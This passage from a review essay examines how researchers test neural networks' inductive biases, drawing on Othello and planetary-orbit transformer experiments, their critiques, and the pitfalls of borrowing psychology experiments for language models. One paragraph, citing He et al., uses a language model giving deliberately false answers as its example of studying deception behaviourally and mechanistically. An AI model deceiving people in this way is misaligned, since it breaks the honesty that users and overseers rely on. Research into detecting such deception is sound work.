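*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the random seed had an especially strong effect on the smaller datasets. Experiments that fine-tune a network on a few ambiguous examples use even less data, so they probably need more runs than an ordinary benchmark.

Researchers outside the company that built a commercial language model can't repeat its pretraining, so they can't tell whether a second model pretrained the same way would have the same bias.

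### Behaviour on new tasks

A hundred networks may behave alike and predict well without having learned the structure that their predictions suggest. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe, described earlier in the planetary orbits example, to detect this. Another of their tests used the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

They trained networks to predict the next move in millions of games. They then gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of each network on 100 labelled sequences. After repeating this with 100 sets of labels, they compared the copies' answers on new sequences. They turned the probe's two checks into scores, one for treating identical boards alike and one for distinguishing different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers carry no information about the board.

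The pretrained transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict the game did not bias the transformer towards the board.

Vafa and colleagues then tested another description, that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. The other four designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, its drawings often contained errors but still implied the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have learned as much about the board as their training task required.

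A low score means little if no learner could do well on the test. For the planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues therefore included an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true positions, velocities and masses. When they fitted formulas to its predictions, they recovered Newton's law for all five samples of solar systems, so a learner with the right information could pass the test.

The probe should also help to predict how useful a network is on other tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello networks to answer three new questions about the board, such as which colour had more pieces. They report that networks with better probe scores did better, with correlations for accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. But the paper omits the signs of these correlations. When recalculated from its published results for all ten networks (five designs, with and without pretraining), they have the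 same sizes but are negative, so networks with better combined scores did worse. An untrained network with an extreme score accounts for part of the negative correlation, but the correlations are still about −0.5 without it.

Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy in predicting which colour had more pieces from 75 to 96 per cent, although its probe scores had not improved. The Othello scores do not reliably predict how well a network will learn a sensible new task, though they may describe how it extrapolates from 100 random labels.

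Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, raise a different objection about the planets. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, a list of numbers that started out random, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the codes represented positions only roughly, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

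Giving the network plain coordinates instead of bins removes this obstacle, but Vafa and colleagues had found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up as the network predicts one position after another, and that adding noise to the earlier positions during training makes the network more robust. With the added noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

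This explains why the network that Vafa and colleagues tested generalised badly, but it doesn't refute their result. The way a network receives its input helps determine its inductive bias. However, the result can't be extended to transformers in general. Liu and colleagues judged their improved networks by what they could read from the internal activity, so we don't yet know whether those networks would pass the probe.

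The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* makes the smaller complaint that the term "foundation model" should refer to large systems with many uses. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three such systems, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the gravitational force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models learned from the prompt rather than by fine-tuning, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

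### Experiments borrowed from psychology

The prompt in that last test did not say that the missing numbers were forces. This is a sensible precaution, because a language model that recognises a problem may recall the answer instead of working it out. The risk is especially high with published psychology experiments, since a model trained on descriptions of them was probably trained on the results too. McCoy and Griffiths similarly note that if ChatGPT did well on their language tests, they could not tell whether this was due to its inductive bias or its previous exposure to English.

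The easiest remedy is to change the experiment's story, as Zhu and Griffiths did when they replaced genes with pencils, dogs and psychics. This prevents a model from just repeating a memorised passage, but the model might still recognise the underlying design. If the training text is public, as it is for GPT-J, researchers can search it for the experiment, but a search for matching wording will miss paraphrases and textbook summaries.

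A stronger remedy is to change the experiment so that the correct prediction differs from the published result. Suppose a paper reports that people who learned from the partial-exposure set call the green circle a dax 59 per cent of the time. The exemplar model with equal attention predicts this figure, and a language model reproduces it. The researcher then shows the purple circle three times instead of once. With the same parameters, the exemplar model now predicts "dax" 37 per cent of the time. If the language model stays at 59 per cent, the exemplar description is wrong, and the language model may instead be recalling the published figure or following a noisy colour rule.

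A network's answers can also depend on details of the prompt that the cognitive model leaves out. Allen and colleagues (2025) found that the order in which a description mentioned features affected the answers, and Samanta and colleagues (2026) found the same for whether coin flips were presented together or one at a time. A bias fitted to one version of a prompt may therefore disappear when the prompt changes.

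Psychologists address this problem with multiverse analysis. The researcher repeats a study with every reasonable combination of choices and reports how often the conclusion holds. With four wordings, two orders of features, three temperatures and two ways of presenting the examples, there are 48 versions. *Towards a psychological science of neural network behaviour* (2022), a doctoral thesis, adapts the method to machine learning, where running every version may take too much computation. It uses a Gaussian process to approximate the results of the full set and to choose which experiments to run. The thesis applies this to disputes about training methods, but the same approach would also work for prompts.

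Even a test that avoids these problems can measure something different in a network than in people. In a slot-machine experiment, people have to remember earlier payouts, so a low learning rate may partly reflect forgetting. Claude had the whole list of payouts in its prompt, so the same fitted parameter can't mean the same thing for both, even if the values match.

Researchers have to use data from networks to establish whether a test is valid for networks. If two experiments both measure willingness to explore, they should rank a large set of language models in a similar order. The scores should also predict behavior outside the experiments, such as how many different approaches a model tries when its first attempt at a programming task fails.

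### Behaviour and mechanism

A description could pass all these checks and still leave open how the network computes its answers. For example, the distilled networks learned formal languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, so nobody could tell the two apart from how well they learned. The Bayesian learner searched through explicit rules, which took between one minute and seven days per language. The networks instead adjusted their weights, which never took longer than two and a half minutes.

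He et al. use deception as an example of how the questions differ. A behavioural study can show which situations lead a language model to give false answers. Other methods are needed to find out how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and which parts of the network are involved. They recommend using each kind of study to constrain the others and investigating any conflicts between their results.

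Liu and colleagues found that similar predictions can come from different internal representations. They trained transformers on planetary orbits and varied how many past positions each could use. In principle, two positions are enough for a Newtonian calculation, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. With a hundred, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover the quantities used in each method from the network's internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

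| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately. Someone choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that represented force less precisely. But the differences in the table are fairly small, and they don't show that either network used these quantities to make its predictions.

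Studies of networks' internal computations have supported the behavioural description of the Othello networks. Vafa and colleagues had concluded from behaviour that their networks relied on partial shortcuts. They cite a 2024 analysis of a GPT network trained on Othello, which found that its internal computations resembled a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game. Nikankin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2024 about a language model doing arithmetic. The agreement is encouraging, but neither study examined the networks that Vafa and colleagues had tested, and finding many shortcuts does not confirm that those networks group boards by legal moves.

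For the planetary orbits, the internal evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but kept the pretrained transformer's weights fixed. They fitted one linear formula to predict the force from the network's internal activity, then tested it on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. Its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05. A linear formula applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the network's own computation.

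Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroyed the structure it was supposed to reveal. It changed the deeper layers most, and made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from them. Mass remained as easy to read as before. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, which they think made the network more likely to learn shortcuts.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In simulations of a supernova, none of the pretrained networks predicted the explosion well, and linear formulas fitted to their internal activity reached a correlation of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, so the network had evidently learned something from the fine-tuning data that it had not learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning an untrained copy on the same data, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello, would show how much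 of a result comes from the fine-tuning data.

The objection does not overturn the original finding about inductive bias. If a small amount of fine-tuning makes a network stop using a Newtonian representation, the network has little inductive bias toward using it in that situation. Vafa and colleagues also obtained a nonsensical law when they pretrained a network on simpler two-body systems and included part of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The new evidence does undermine the stronger claim that the pretrained network had learned nothing resembling Newton's law.

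The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contained the correct inverse-square term, but also a leftover term that they attribute to noise. This doesn't show that the network used the information to predict orbits. A better test would be to change the part of the internal activity that represents force and see whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

Researchers could also run the inductive bias probe on the networks that Liu and colleagues trained. If the network limited to two positions learned to predict forces from fewer examples than the one given a hundred, its internal representation would help explain its inductive bias. If both learned equally slowly, the force that can be read from the internal representation would have little to do with how they generalise. Researchers would need to train each version several times, since a single pair of networks might differ by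 chance.
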